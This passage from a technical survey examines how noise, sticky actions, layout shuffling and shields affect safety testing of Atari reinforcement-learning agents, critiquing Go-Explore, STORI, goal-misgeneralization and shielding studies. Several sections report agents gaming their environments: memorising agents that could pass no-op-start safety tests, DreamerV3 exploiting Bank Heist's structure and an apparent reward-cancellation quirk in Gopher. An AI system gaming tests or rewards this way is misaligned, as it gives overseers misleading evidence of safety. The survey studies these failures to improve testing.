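The scores also don't measure safety. In Freeway, sticky actions lowered DQN's score by only 0.6 crossings per episode. But the game doesn't deduct points for collisions, so collisions could have increased much more than the score suggests.

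Random starts would not have exposed the Brute. Machado and colleagues say that methods like it still perform well with no-op starts and human starts. No-op starts produce at most 31 starting states, so the Brute can memorise a separate sequence of moves for each one. An agent that has learned only these sequences could therefore pass a safety test that uses no-op starts.

*Dopamine* (2018), by Castro, Moitra and colleagues, describes a software library for training agents. It repeated the comparison with newer agents, again training them separately with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, although Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines several improvements, scored higher with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow outscored DQN in both settings.

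The ranking was less stable in Seaquest, where Castro and colleagues compared four agents under the settings from each agent's original publication and under the library's defaults. C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN led under the defaults. The defaults include sticky actions, but they also stop treating a lost life as the end of an episode and change several learning settings for most of the agents, so sticky actions may not have caused the reversal. Anyone who chooses between agents by their rank in a test should still check whether the rank holds under different settings.

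### Finished agents under new noise

Before the ALE had sticky actions, two researchers had already tested finished agents. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, took two agents from earlier work, both produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks instead of training them step by step. One had evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorise action sequences. The other had evolved with a random action in 0.5% of frames. Hausknecht and Stone then ran both in 61 games with three kinds of noise:

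- a start delayed by 0 to 499 no-ops
- a random action, with some probability, on each frame
- a repeat of the last requested action for an extra frame, with some probability, which Machado and colleagues treat as equivalent to sticky actions.

Random actions sharply reduced the memorising agent's scores even at a probability of 0.5% per frame, which is about 90 random actions in a five-minute game of 18,000 frames. Repeated actions reduced its scores just as much but had very little effect on the other agent. Hausknecht and Stone preferred repeated actions because they wanted noise that separates memorising agents from the rest. Sticky actions later became the ALE's standard for much the same reason.

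The delayed starts changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero with and without them. They also hurt the agent that had evolved with noise, which led Hausknecht and Stone to suspect that delayed starts were too harsh. Their longest delay is more than eight seconds, while the usual 30 no-ops last half a second. In games where enemies attack immediately, an agent that stands still for eight seconds may be in serious trouble before its first move. If the deployed agent never waits that long, failures from such starts overstate the risk.

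This is the right design for a question about finished agents, but the results are coarse. Hausknecht and Stone evaluated each condition once over the 61 games and converted the scores to a common scale, so the plots show which agent's performance fell more but not how many points it lost in a particular game. They also compared only two agents. The agent evolved with random actions performed well with repeated actions but poorly with long delays at the start, so noise during training can sometimes help against a different kind of noise.

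### Go-Explore and the dispute over determinism

The best figures on finished agents came out of a public argument. In November 2018, a team at Uber AI Labs announced record scores in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores a maze of trap-filled rooms. Rewards are so rare that ordinary learning agents usually fail to leave the first room. The announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018), describes a method that openly relies on determinism and then tries to remove that reliance.

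In the exploration phase, Go-Explore builds an archive of situations it has reached and the best known route to each. It repeats this loop:

1. Pick a situation from the archive.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state of the emulator.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new situations to the archive. If the random actions reached a known situation by a better route, such as one with a higher score, replace the old route.

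The method keeps its archive small by shrinking each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness and treating screens that then look the same as one situation. Another version instead uses knowledge of the game to identify a situation by the player's position, room, level and number of keys. The exploration phase uses no neural network. It produces a list of actions that works only if the game responds exactly as before, so even a short delay at the start can make it fail.

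The robustification phase turns such lists into a policy that still works when there is noise. The team used the "backward algorithm", which starts training a neural network near the end of a recorded route. Once the network reaches the end often enough, the algorithm moves the starting point further back, until the network can play the whole route. The team added random no-ops at the start of these training games. The finished network chooses its actions based on what the screen shows.

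#### Were the scores comparable?

The announcement reported an average of 35,410 points without knowledge of the game and 469,209 with it, against a previous record of 11,347. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, pointed out that the comparison was unequal because the Uber team had tested with no-op starts only, while the previous record was set with sticky actions as well. Irpan thought the team could easily fix this by repeating the robustification phase with sticky actions.

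Lehman and colleagues replied within days that they had followed a convention dating from 2015 and had not known of the shift to sticky actions. They first tested their existing networks with sticky actions and then trained new ones with them. Together with the original results, this gives three conditions:

| Game and version | Trained and tested with no-op starts | Trained with no-op starts, tested with sticky actions | Trained and tested with sticky actions |
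|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, with game knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, with game knowledge | Over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The reply gives a score of 19,540 for the version with game knowledge and 72,543 for the version without it. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the weaker version would then have doubled its score when the game became noisier. The table reverses the two scores.

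The middle column shows how trained agents scored when tested with a kind of noise that was new to them. The two Montezuma's Revenge agents lost 45% and 85% of their scores, and the Pitfall agent lost more than three-quarters. All three still beat the previous records, so comparing them only with earlier agents would have hidden the loss. Training with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the lost score for the Pitfall agent and the Montezuma's Revenge agent without game knowledge, but the one with game knowledge still scored 40% less than it had with no-op starts.

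These networks had already done well with random starts, a test that many researchers accepted as a check on memorisation. Those results did not show that the networks could handle random interference during play. A safety test that varied only the starts could mislead in the same way if the controls were unreliable in deployment.

#### Is deterministic training a problem?

Irpan objected more strongly to how Go-Explore was trained. It loaded saved states in both phases, which competing methods did not do. Earlier work with simulated robots had found that a wider range of starting states could improve results more than almost any change of algorithm. Irpan sees Montezuma's Revenge as a test of general learning methods, in which researchers deliberately withhold some information about the game. On this view, solving it with the ability to load saved states, which many real tasks do not offer,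 misses the purpose of the test.

Irpan also doubted that a policy can always be made robust afterwards, using an archery range as an example. A tiny target is worth 100 points and a wide one 50. Without wind, the best plan is to aim at the tiny target every time. Suppose wind cuts the chance of hitting the tiny target to 30% and the wide one to 90%. The tiny target is now worth an average of 30 points per shot and the wide one 45. A method that first finds the best plan without wind and then practises it in wind would practise the wrong plan. The same could happen with safety if the best route without noise passes within one frame of a trap.

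Lehman and colleagues answered that the field had been mixing up two requirements, that the final policy handle randomness and that the learning algorithm handle randomness while it learns. They accepted the first. They considered the second necessary when an agent must learn directly in the real world, but not when a simulator is available. They expected most applications to train in simulators, because current algorithms need a great deal of experience and take unsafe actions while learning. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two requirements and acknowledged that they had not yet tested Go-Explore on the second, harder one.

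The full paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), followed in January. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) reported results with sticky actions for 11 games that had been difficult for earlier methods. Without game knowledge, their method averaged 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under sticky actions. They also built a version that never loads a saved state. It trains a network to return to stored situations by playing, so it can learn in a random environment from the start. With game knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, compared with 1,731,645 and 102,571 for the version that loads saved states.

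The method works without determinism or saved states, as the Uber team had predicted. But the version with access to saved states scored about 18 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge, so Irpan was right that access matters when comparing methods. The gap might shrink with more training, because the version without saved states was still improving when the runs ended.

The evidence on the archery problem is mixed. In seven of the 11 games, the final policy scored higher with noise than the exploration phase had scored without it. But in Gravitar the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588, and in Venture from 3,074 to 2,281. Some routes in these games may depend on timing that sticky actions make impossible, although incomplete training could also explain the lower scores. Ecoffet and colleagues say that irreproducible lucky sequences were not a major obstacle in their experiments but could be one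 elsewhere.

Once a policy is trained, its failure probability depends only on the policy and the setting in which it runs, so deterministic training is not in itself a problem for safety testing. If test episodes follow the deployment distribution, a policy that practised a route too close to the traps will fail often in the test. Comparability is the criticism that matters for safety testing, because a test with the wrong noise measures the wrong failure probability.

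Ecoffet and colleagues also used separate episodes to choose and to score their networks, a precaution that safety testers should copy. During training they saved many versions of each network, tested the most promising on 100 episodes each, then ran the best on 1,000 new episodes and counted only those results. The version that does best among many has usually been lucky as well as good, so the episodes used to choose it make it look better than it is. If a developer chooses the version with the fewest failures, its failure rate in those same episodes will understate the risk.

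### Frame settings

Settings that add no randomness can also change results. Castro varied the frame skip in the same experiments that varied the number of recent frames given to the network, training DQN agents on five Atari games with five seeds for each condition. Castro found that the frame skip had a large effect on scores too, as did restricting the agent to the actions that matter in a particular game and ending an episode when the player loses a life.

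These choices can distort a comparison between noise levels if they change along with the noise. Machado and colleagues used a frame skip of 5, while most software now uses 4. At a stickiness of 0.25, the environment completely ignores a change of action one time in 1,024 with a skip of 5, but one time in 256 with a skip of 4. Two laboratories that both report "sticky actions at 0.25" may therefore be testing agents that face different amounts of interference per decision and react at different speeds.

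The choice of games also matters. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset, which is a reason for caution about any study that covers only a few games.

### Random events and hidden information

The widest recent comparison of noise types is *STORI*, the 2025 benchmark whose categories of uncertainty appeared earlier. Barsainyan and colleagues used it to study two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM. Both learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what the game will do next, and use its predictions to improve their play. For each game and noise type, the researchers trained an agent for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, with three seeds. They then averaged the scores over 100 test episodes. These are some of the results:

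| Agent and game | Standard game | Random replacement of actions | Random events | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Breakout | 61 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| STORM, Breakout | 24 | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| DreamerV3, Boxing | 84 | 39 | 43 | 57 |
| STORM, Boxing | 86 | 29 | 55 | 53 |
| DreamerV3, Gopher | 3,235 | 1,137 | 11,334 | 1,521 |
| STORM, Gopher | 3,812 | 1,304 | 951 | 936 |
| DreamerV3, Bank Heist | 562 | 198 | 664 | 850 |
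| STORM, Bank Heist | 1,016 | 128 | 468 | 43 |

The hidden information is most of the ball's path in Breakout, the opponent in Boxing, the animal's tunnels in Gopher, and the city blocks in 75% of Bank Heist frames.

Randomly replacing actions with a probability of 0.3 reduced both agents' scores by more than half in every game. The other columns show no such pattern. In Bank Heist, hiding the city blocks reduced STORM's score to 4% of its standard level, while DreamerV3's average rose. STORM scored higher than DreamerV3 in the standard game but much lower with the blocks hidden.

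Many of these averages are too uncertain to support fine distinctions. DreamerV3 averaged 61 points in Breakout with a spread of 42 across seeds, and 850 in Bank Heist with a spread of 514. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each noise type, so the table doesn't show whether an agent trained with one type would cope with another. The difficulty of each type in the table depends heavily on the game and the agent, which is a reason not to assume that an agent would cope with a type it wasn't trained on.

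#### What the scores conceal

A change in score may be a poor measure of how well an agent handles uncertainty. In Breakout with random events, an agent that returned the ball as well as before would score about a quarter less, because a quarter of its hits on bricks no longer count. STORM's score fell 32%, so the new rule may account for most of its loss. If the safety property were that the agent never misses the ball, the score could fall 32% with almost no increase in risk.

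Higher scores can also be misleading. DreamerV3 did well in Bank Heist with hidden blocks by staying close to the city gates. It moved back and forth between cities and robbed the banks nearby, so it rarely had to drive through the parts that the noise affected. Barsainyan and colleagues call this exploiting the game's structure and do not count it as robustness. A tester who saw only the score would conclude that the agent copes with hidden streets, but the test would provide very little evidence about the risk if the agent had to cross a whole city in deployment.

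Adding randomness to a game can also give agents new ways to score. In Gopher, the player is a farmer who fills holes to protect carrots. In the modified version, when the farmer tries to fill a hole, 30% of the time it stays open and the reward is cancelled. DreamerV3's average score in this version was more than three times its average in the standard game, and the spread of its scores was larger than their average. Barsainyan and colleagues suspect that the agent found a quirk in the way their code cancels rewards. Before relying on a noisy test environment, testers should watch some of the highest- and lowest-scoring episodes.

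#### What the world models missed

Barsainyan and colleagues also examined the world models directly. In Bank Heist, they repeated one action for 1,000 steps, first in the standard game and then in the version with random moves to another city. They compared the variance of the game's states with the variance that each model predicted:

| Increase in variance after adding random moves | DreamerV3 | STORM |
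|---|---|---|
| In the game | 299.1 | 323.9 |
| In the model's predictions | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The game became much more variable, and the predictions hardly changed. The paper concludes that the models underestimate variance by a factor of 300, but 300 is a difference, not a ratio. The finding also rests on very few random moves in one game. At a probability of 0.001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps contains one random move on average, and 37% of such runs contain none.

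If a safety method relies on a learned model, that model will tend to understate the risk of rare events that lead to unsafe states. Rare events contribute almost nothing to the model's average prediction error, so training does little to make the model represent them. A shield, which replaces any agent action that could lead to an unsafe state, would make the same error if it used such a model to predict the results of actions.

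The models also adapted poorly when the rules changed. In the version of Bank Heist that starts hiding city blocks partway through an episode, the error in predicting the game grew about sevenfold for DreamerV3 and fivefold for STORM. A further test compared predictions made after seeing the city blocks with predictions made while they were hidden. DreamerV3's predictions were worse by 1.15 on average when the blocks were hidden, but the spread across six cases was 2.46, so this difference could easily be chance. Barsainyan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this test that DreamerV3's model is the more brittle one.

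### Shuffled layouts

None of the noise described so far changes a game's basic layout. Other experiments generate new layouts, which can expose a different kind of failure. In the platform game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

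No amount of testing with the original levels could have revealed this. When the coin is always at the end, an agent that pursues the end of the level and an agent that pursues the coin can behave identically in every possible episode. Tests must vary the coin's position, not just the terrain and enemies, to tell the two apart.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the training. When they put the coin in a random place in only a few per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often at test time. Much more variation in other features had not had this effect. The researchers knew which feature to vary, but a developer who doesn't suspect that two features always occur together has no reason to separate them.

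Most of the experiments above measure score, which can drop without a safety failure, as when an agent misses a coin. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton and colleagues (2019) counted dangerous failures directly. They trained agents on a limited number of gridworlds, simple mazes of square cells in which some cells are deadly, and then tested the agents on new ones. Agents that performed perfectly in the training mazes could still enter deadly cells in unfamiliar mazes.

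Training several networks and averaging their estimates before choosing an action greatly reduced the number of catastrophes in the gridworlds, as did a classifier that learned to recognise dangerous actions and block them. Similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, so success in gridworlds does not show that a safety measure will work in other environments. However, disagreement between the networks helped to predict a catastrophe in CoinRun a few steps ahead, early enough in principle for the agent to ask a person for help.

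*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) compares two ways of choosing training layouts for gridworlds. One generates them at random, and the other concentrates on layouts where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own score. Random generation gives little weight to rare layouts. If one level in 1,000 has the coin in an unusual place, an agent that always misses it there loses at most 0.1% of its average score. The agent's regret on that level is high, however, so a method that looks for high regret will train on it repeatedly. In the paper's experiments, agents trained on high-regret layouts were less likely to pursue the wrong goal, although the method did not work in every case.

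The search for high regret can still find only levels that the generator can produce, so if the generator always puts the coin at the end, the search cannot find a level with the coin elsewhere. Searching also changes how often each layout occurs, so the failure rate among the selected levels does not estimate the failure probability in deployment.

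## Checking every starting state of Atari agents

Most of the experiments above measured scores, and none ran every possible episode. But when no-op starts are the only source of randomness, a deterministic agent has at most 31 possible episodes, so a tester can run them all. Giacobbe and Kroening did this for seven trained agents, checking explicit safety properties instead of scores. Their results are exact for the starts they tried, but some of their conclusions are about noise they did not test.

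### Forty-three safety properties

The ALE reports the score and, in many games, the number of lives left, but it does not define unsafe states. Giacobbe and Kroening therefore wrote 43 safety properties by hand for 30 games. They call their choice of properties highly subjective. The counts differ in the published extended abstract, which covers 42 properties, 31 games and six agents. The figures below come from the full paper unless stated otherwise.

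The console's memory holds the full state of the game, so a property could in principle refer to it directly. Giacobbe and Kroening found it too difficult to work out what the individual bytes mean. Their program instead labels states using what the emulator puts out:

| Source of the label | Example of an unsafe state | How the program recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Life counter | The player loses a life | The counter is lower than in the previous state |
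| Reward | The opponent knocks the player out in Boxing | The negative rewards add up to −100 |
| Screen | The player's gun overheats in Assault | Pixels of a certain colour appear in a certain place |

Screen labels are necessary when a game punishes different failures in the same way. In Assault, a shooting game, the player loses a life by overheating the gun or getting hit, so the life counter does not show which happened. Giacobbe and Kroening say these labels took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. A faulty label can report a violation that did not happen or miss one that did, and running more episodes does not correct either error.

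The properties vary greatly in difficulty. Giacobbe and Kroening call a property shallow if recent actions cause every violation, meaning that the player could still have stayed safe from some state at most 10 frames (a sixth of a second) before the unsafe one. Avoiding overheating in Assault is shallow because the player only has to stop firing. Staying on the court in Double Dunk, a basketball game, is also shallow because the player only has to turn back.

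A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to reach 10% of a human reference score. One example is never missing all the pins in Bowling. This property is not shallow, since the ball may miss the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. The extended abstract instead calls a property minimal if random agents satisfy it more than half the time. Under that definition, satisfying a minimal property is very weak evidence of safe behaviour, because an agent with no skill usually satisfies it too.

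Most of the remaining properties are hard to satisfy. In Bowling, for example, one property counts a state as unsafe if the player fails to score a strike, and even a good player could not avoid that for a whole game. If every agent violates such a property, the reason may be the strictness of the property more than any flaw in the agents.

The project's code and conference poster also sort properties into these groups differently. The code, in a copy published by grockious as *bounded-prescience*, classes a rule violation in Double Dunk (shooting before clearing the ball) as shallow, while the poster by Giacobbe and Kroening lists it with the harder properties. Any claim about "all shallow properties" therefore depends on which list the reader uses.

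### Following each start to the end

Giacobbe and Kroening chose the agents by ranking 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each placed in the top five. They kept A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow, the highest-ranked algorithms with published trained agents, and added the older DQN for comparison. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, so there were seven agents in all.

The check for one agent and one property works as follows:

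1. Reset the game and perform i no-ops, starting with i = 0.
2. Hand control to the agent and let it play until the game ends or five minutes have passed.
3. Label every state along the way as safe or unsafe.
4. Repeat with one more no-op each time, up to i = 29.

The agent satisfies the property only if none of the 30 episodes contains an unsafe state. Giacobbe and Kroening call this method explicit-state exploration because it visits the actual states one by one. Many other verification methods are symbolic, which means they reason about a mathematical description of the environment. These games have no such description because their rules are in the emulator's code, but explicit-state exploration only needs to run the emulator.

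The check is also quick. Testing seven agents from 30 starts in each of 30 games takes 6,300 episodes, or at most 525 hours of play, and an emulator can run much faster than real time.

The check requires each start to lead to exactly one episode, so the agent must be deterministic. Giacobbe and Kroening treat all seven agents as deterministic. However, A3C trains a network that gives a probability for each action. If a developer deploys a version that samples its actions from those probabilities, that version has far more than 30 possible episodes, and the check does not cover them.

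### What the agents did

Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, only 72 (24%) passed. Twenty-four of the 43 properties failed for every agent, and only four held for every agent, three of them minimal. Some agents satisfied properties that people find difficult, such as never losing a life in a particular game. But every agent let the gun overheat in Assault, which it could have prevented by briefly not firing.

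IQN produced the most safe episodes, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but none reached 50%. Two implementations of DQN also differed noticeably. A tester therefore cannot assume that a safety result for one trained network holds for another trained with the same algorithm.

Safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69, so reward accounts for about half of the variation in safety (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Part of this correlation is built in, because some properties use the reward as their label. For example, losing a Boxing match both lowers an agent's score and violates a property. Giacobbe and Kroening later prevented some violations with a shield and found that average rewards rose only marginally. When avoiding violations adds little reward, training on reward does little to teach an agent to avoid them.

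#### Two descriptions of the same results

Giacobbe and Kroening write in their analysis that most of their properties "are consistently violated", but in their conclusion they write that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time" and that relatively rare violations remain. If both statements are about episodes, they contradict each other, and the data support the first. DQN violated at least 26 of the 43 properties in all 30 episodes, and even IQN, the safest agent, violated at least 21 in all 30.

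The conclusion might be true of moments within an episode. Suppose an agent commits a violation in 0.2% of its decisions, independently of what happened before. It behaves safely 99.8% of the time, but a five-minute episode contains 4,500 decisions, so its chance of completing one without a violation is about 1 in 8,000. Anyone who reports that an agent is "safe most of the time" needs to specify whether they mean decisions or episodes.

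### Do the results show insensitivity to noise?

For most combinations of agent and property, either all 30 episodes were safe or all 30 were unsafe. Giacobbe and Kroening conclude that their properties are robust and "insensitive to any non-deterministic noise" from the game and the agent, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports.

One problem is that the episodes are long enough to hide whether failures are random. The imaginary agent that fails at random in 0.2% of its decisions would have a more than 99% chance of failing in all 30 episodes. A tester would see the same result from an agent that always fails at the same point. The tester could tell the two apart by using shorter episodes or by looking at when the first violation occurs in each episode. Giacobbe and Kroening recorded how many steps each violation took, but they based their conclusion on the share of safe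 episodes.

A uniform result can also arise because the 30 episodes are nearly the same. In some games, a short delay has little or no effect. If all 30 delays lead to the same course of play, the agent can only score 0 or 30 out of 30, even if it is sensitive to other disturbances.

Most importantly, the experiment included only one kind of noise. Giacobbe and Kroening describe sticky actions, random frame skips and human starts, but they tested none of them. The Go-Explore networks also did well with no-op starts but scored much lower under sticky actions. A lower score does not prove that safety would suffer as much, but nobody can safely assume that it wouldn't.

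A direct test would run the same agents with sticky actions and count the safe episodes again. Nobody could run every possible episode, but a tester could run all those that differ from a known episode by a single delay. With a frame skip of 4, each of the 4,500 decisions can arrive one, two, three or four frames late, which gives at most 18,000 variants per start and 540,000 for all 30 starts. Allowing two delays raises the number to about 162 million per start. The single-delay test would show whether delaying one action can make any of the agent's safe episodes unsafe. It would not give a failure probability, because almost every real episode with sticky actions contains many delays.

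#### What carries over to other settings

A violation found in the check disproves the worst-case claim for the tested setting, provided that the label is correct. The tester has the starting state and the complete sequence of actions, so anyone with the same emulator can replay the violation.

The violation also disproves the worst-case claim if the tester adds sticky actions to the same starts. Sticky actions never make a delay certain, so the original episode can still occur, though its probability may be extremely small. The same holds for random frame skips if they include the fixed frame skip that the tester used. The failure probability under the new noise could be higher or lower than before.

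A pass under these conditions does not guarantee a pass under others. According to the poster, the delays range from 0 to 30, and running the agent with each one visits every reachable state. This is true if the environment has no other randomness and the tester runs each episode to its real end. Sticky actions would make other states reachable, and a different seed for the emulator's memory might too. The five-minute limit also excludes anything that happens later in an episode.

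Within the tested setting, however, the results are exact. If each of the 30 delays is equally likely and three of them lead to an unsafe episode, the failure probability over five minutes is 10%, with no sampling error and no need for a confidence bound. Marzari and colleagues note that empirical tests alone cannot rule out failures. This check can rule them out within its setting only because so few episodes are possible there.

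### The bounded-prescience shield

Giacobbe and Kroening then tried to make the agents safer without retraining them. Their bounded-prescience shield uses the emulator to look a fixed number of steps, H, into the future. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It saves the emulator's state and lets the agent play ahead for H steps. If every state is safe, it goes back and executes the agent's action.
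2. If it meets an unsafe state, it rolls the emulator back and tries other sequences of actions.
3. Among the actions that begin at least one safe sequence of H steps, it executes the one that the agent rates highest.
4. If there is no safe sequence, it executes the agent's original choice.

The shield allows an action if at least one continuation is safe. In their introduction, Giacobbe and Kroening describe a stricter rule, under which every continuation must be safe, but their formal definition uses the weaker one. The weaker rule makes sense in a deterministic game, because the shield can later follow the safe sequence it has found. The stricter rule would block nearly every action in Freeway. It would even block waiting at the roadside, because the chicken could walk into a car two steps later.

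The shield looks ahead only five steps, or a third of a second if each step lasts the usual four frames. A sequence of actions can be safe for all five steps and still end in a position where a collision on the sixth is unavoidable. When the agent reaches that position, the shield finds no safe sequence and returns control to the agent. The shield therefore guarantees safety only in games where the player can always escape danger within five steps.

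#### Results with a five-step look-ahead

The full paper reports results for DQN and IQN from the same 30 starting states. With a shield that looked five steps ahead, both agents satisfied every shallow property in all 30 episodes. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix the violations that Giacobbe and Kroening considered simple. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties, mainly where the agent had been safe from most starting states but not all.

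The shield did little for the other properties. DQN violated 26 properties in every episode without the shield and still violated all 26 in every episode with it. The same was true of 21 properties for IQN. In the extended abstract, which covers six agents, the number of properties that no agent satisfied fell only from 24 to 22. Many of these failures begin long before the shield can detect them. The shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead to prevent a missed throw in Bowling.

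A longer look-ahead quickly takes too much computation. With n actions per step, there are nᴴ sequences of length H. For 18 actions, that is about 1.9 million sequences at five steps and 34 million at six. The shield rarely has to try them all, because the agent's own plan is usually safe, and confirming this takes a single run of five steps. The shield also stores unsafe sequences from one decision to the next.

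#### Why the shield needs a deterministic emulator

In a deterministic game, restoring a saved state and repeating the same actions always gives the same result, so the look-ahead shows exactly what will happen. With noise, the same action can have several results, so one safe run doesn't show that the action is safe.

The test must then treat the agent's choices differently from the random outcomes. The shield can choose the actions, so one good action is enough at each step. It cannot choose the outcomes, so all of them must be safe. Call a state 0-safe if its label is safe. For k of 1 or more, the definition becomes:

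A state is k-safe if it is labeled safe and the agent has at least one action after which every possible next state is (k − 1)-safe.

The shield may execute an action if all its possible outcomes are (H − 1)-safe. This is similar to how a chess program searches for a move that works against every reply. If each action has only one outcome, the definition reduces to the original shield's search for one safe sequence.

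The number of paths grows with the number of outcomes. For 18 actions and a look-ahead of five steps:

| Randomness | Outcomes per action | Paths in a full search | Paths to confirm one safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18⁵ ≈ 1.9 million | 1 |
| Any noise with two outcomes | 2 | 36⁵ ≈ 60 million | 32 |
| Random frame skip with three values | 3 | 54⁵ ≈ 459 million | 243 |
| Sticky actions, frame skip of 4 | 5 | 90⁵ ≈ 5.9 billion | 3,125 |

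These are upper bounds, like the episode counts given earlier. The last column matters most in ordinary play. The original shield is fast because it can usually confirm the agent's plan with one run, but with sticky actions the same confirmation could take up to 3,125 runs.

Strict safety may also be too strong a requirement under sticky actions, as it was for worst-case claims. If the shield chooses the stop action for the chicken in Freeway, the chance that the chicken keeps moving for all 20 frames of the look-ahead is about one in a trillion. A strict shield must account for that outcome, so it might never let the chicken cross. Shields for noisy environments therefore usually accept a small probability of failure.

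A tester who adds noise to the emulator can also make the shield look better than it is. If the saved state includes the random number generator, each look-ahead uses the same random draws as the real game will, so it shows which actions the environment will ignore. A shield would not have this information in deployment, so the test would understate the risk. The look-ahead needs independent random draws.

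### Shields that learn a model of the game

Outside an emulator, nobody can save the state of the world and return to it to test an action several times. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) replaced the emulator with a learned world model. They took their safety labels from Giacobbe and Kroening and trained each agent with the shield already in place.

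At each decision, the program uses the world model to simulate 512 futures in which the agent follows its own policy from the current state. The model predicts 15 steps, and another network estimates the danger beyond that, up to 30 steps, or two seconds. If at least 99% of the futures look safe, the agent may act. Otherwise a backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over.

Goodall and Belardinelli trained one agent with the shield and one without it in each of two games, for 40 million frames. In Assault, the shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and must surface for air, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. With one training run per condition, luck may explain part of these differences.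 Goodall and Belardinelli call the results far from complete.

Later that year, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method, now called AMBS, to five games. They used DreamerV3 as the world model and switched on sticky actions with a probability of 0.25:

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with AMBS | Change | Best score without shield | Best score with AMBS |
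|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Goodall and Belardinelli also trained DreamerV3 with a penalty for violations instead of a shield. That agent committed more violations than the shielded one in every game, and in Kung-Fu Master and the racing game Enduro it committed more than the agent without any protection. Rainbow, which had no safety measure, had the fewest violations in Enduro, 108,000. They could not explain this result, and they again ran each condition only once.

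The counts cover all of training, including the early period when neither the agent nor the world model has learned much, so they show how much damage training might cause, not how safe the finished agent is. Even with shielding, the agent in Enduro still averaged 13 violations per 1,000 steps. A method can remove most violations and still leave an agent that fails in almost every episode.

#### How accurate the model must be

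Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a look-ahead of n steps estimates the risk to within an error ε if, in every state, the total variation distance between the learned model's distribution over next states and the true one is at most ε/n. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of next states. Errors can add up at every step, so a longer look-ahead requires a more accurate model.

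For AMBS, ε is 0.09 and n is 30, so the limit is 0.003. With sticky actions and a frame skip of 4, the environment completely ignores a change of action with a probability of 1 in 256, or about 0.004. A model whose only error was missing this outcome would exceed the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the condition is strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. They did not measure whether DreamerV3 meets it in these games. The *STORI* results described earlier, in which DreamerV3 barely registered rare random events, give reason to doubt that it does.

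Even a perfect model would leave considerable risk. The shield is designed to keep the probability of a violation in the next two seconds below 10%, and it requires 99% of futures to be safe to leave room for error. Five minutes contain 150 such periods. If an agent ran a 10% risk in each, its chance of an episode without a violation would be about 1 in 7 million.

Some newer shields handle model error or noise differently, mostly in small environments. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that simulates the next N steps, in either a learned model or the training simulator, and intervenes if it finds an action unsafe within those steps. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates an exact probabilistic model from a gridworld, such as a slippery cliff beside lava, instead of learning one, and computes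 the shield once before training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield estimates the transition probabilities from experience. By default, it makes pessimistic assumptions where its estimates are uncertain and updates them every 1,000 episodes.

#### RECREG and the limits of its guarantee

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) is the most recent successor for Atari. It checks whether the backup policy could still keep the game safe after the proposed action, whereas AMBS checks whether the agent's own policy would stay safe. This makes RECREG closer to the bounded-prescience shield, which also allows an action if some safe continuation exists, and it interferes less than AMBS with an agent that takes risks it could still escape.

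RECREG also covers properties that depend on the past. One example for Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single screen does not show how long ago the submarine picked up the diver. In small environments, RECREG adds a record of the relevant history to the state, while in Seaquest it relies on the world model's summary of past screens and actions.

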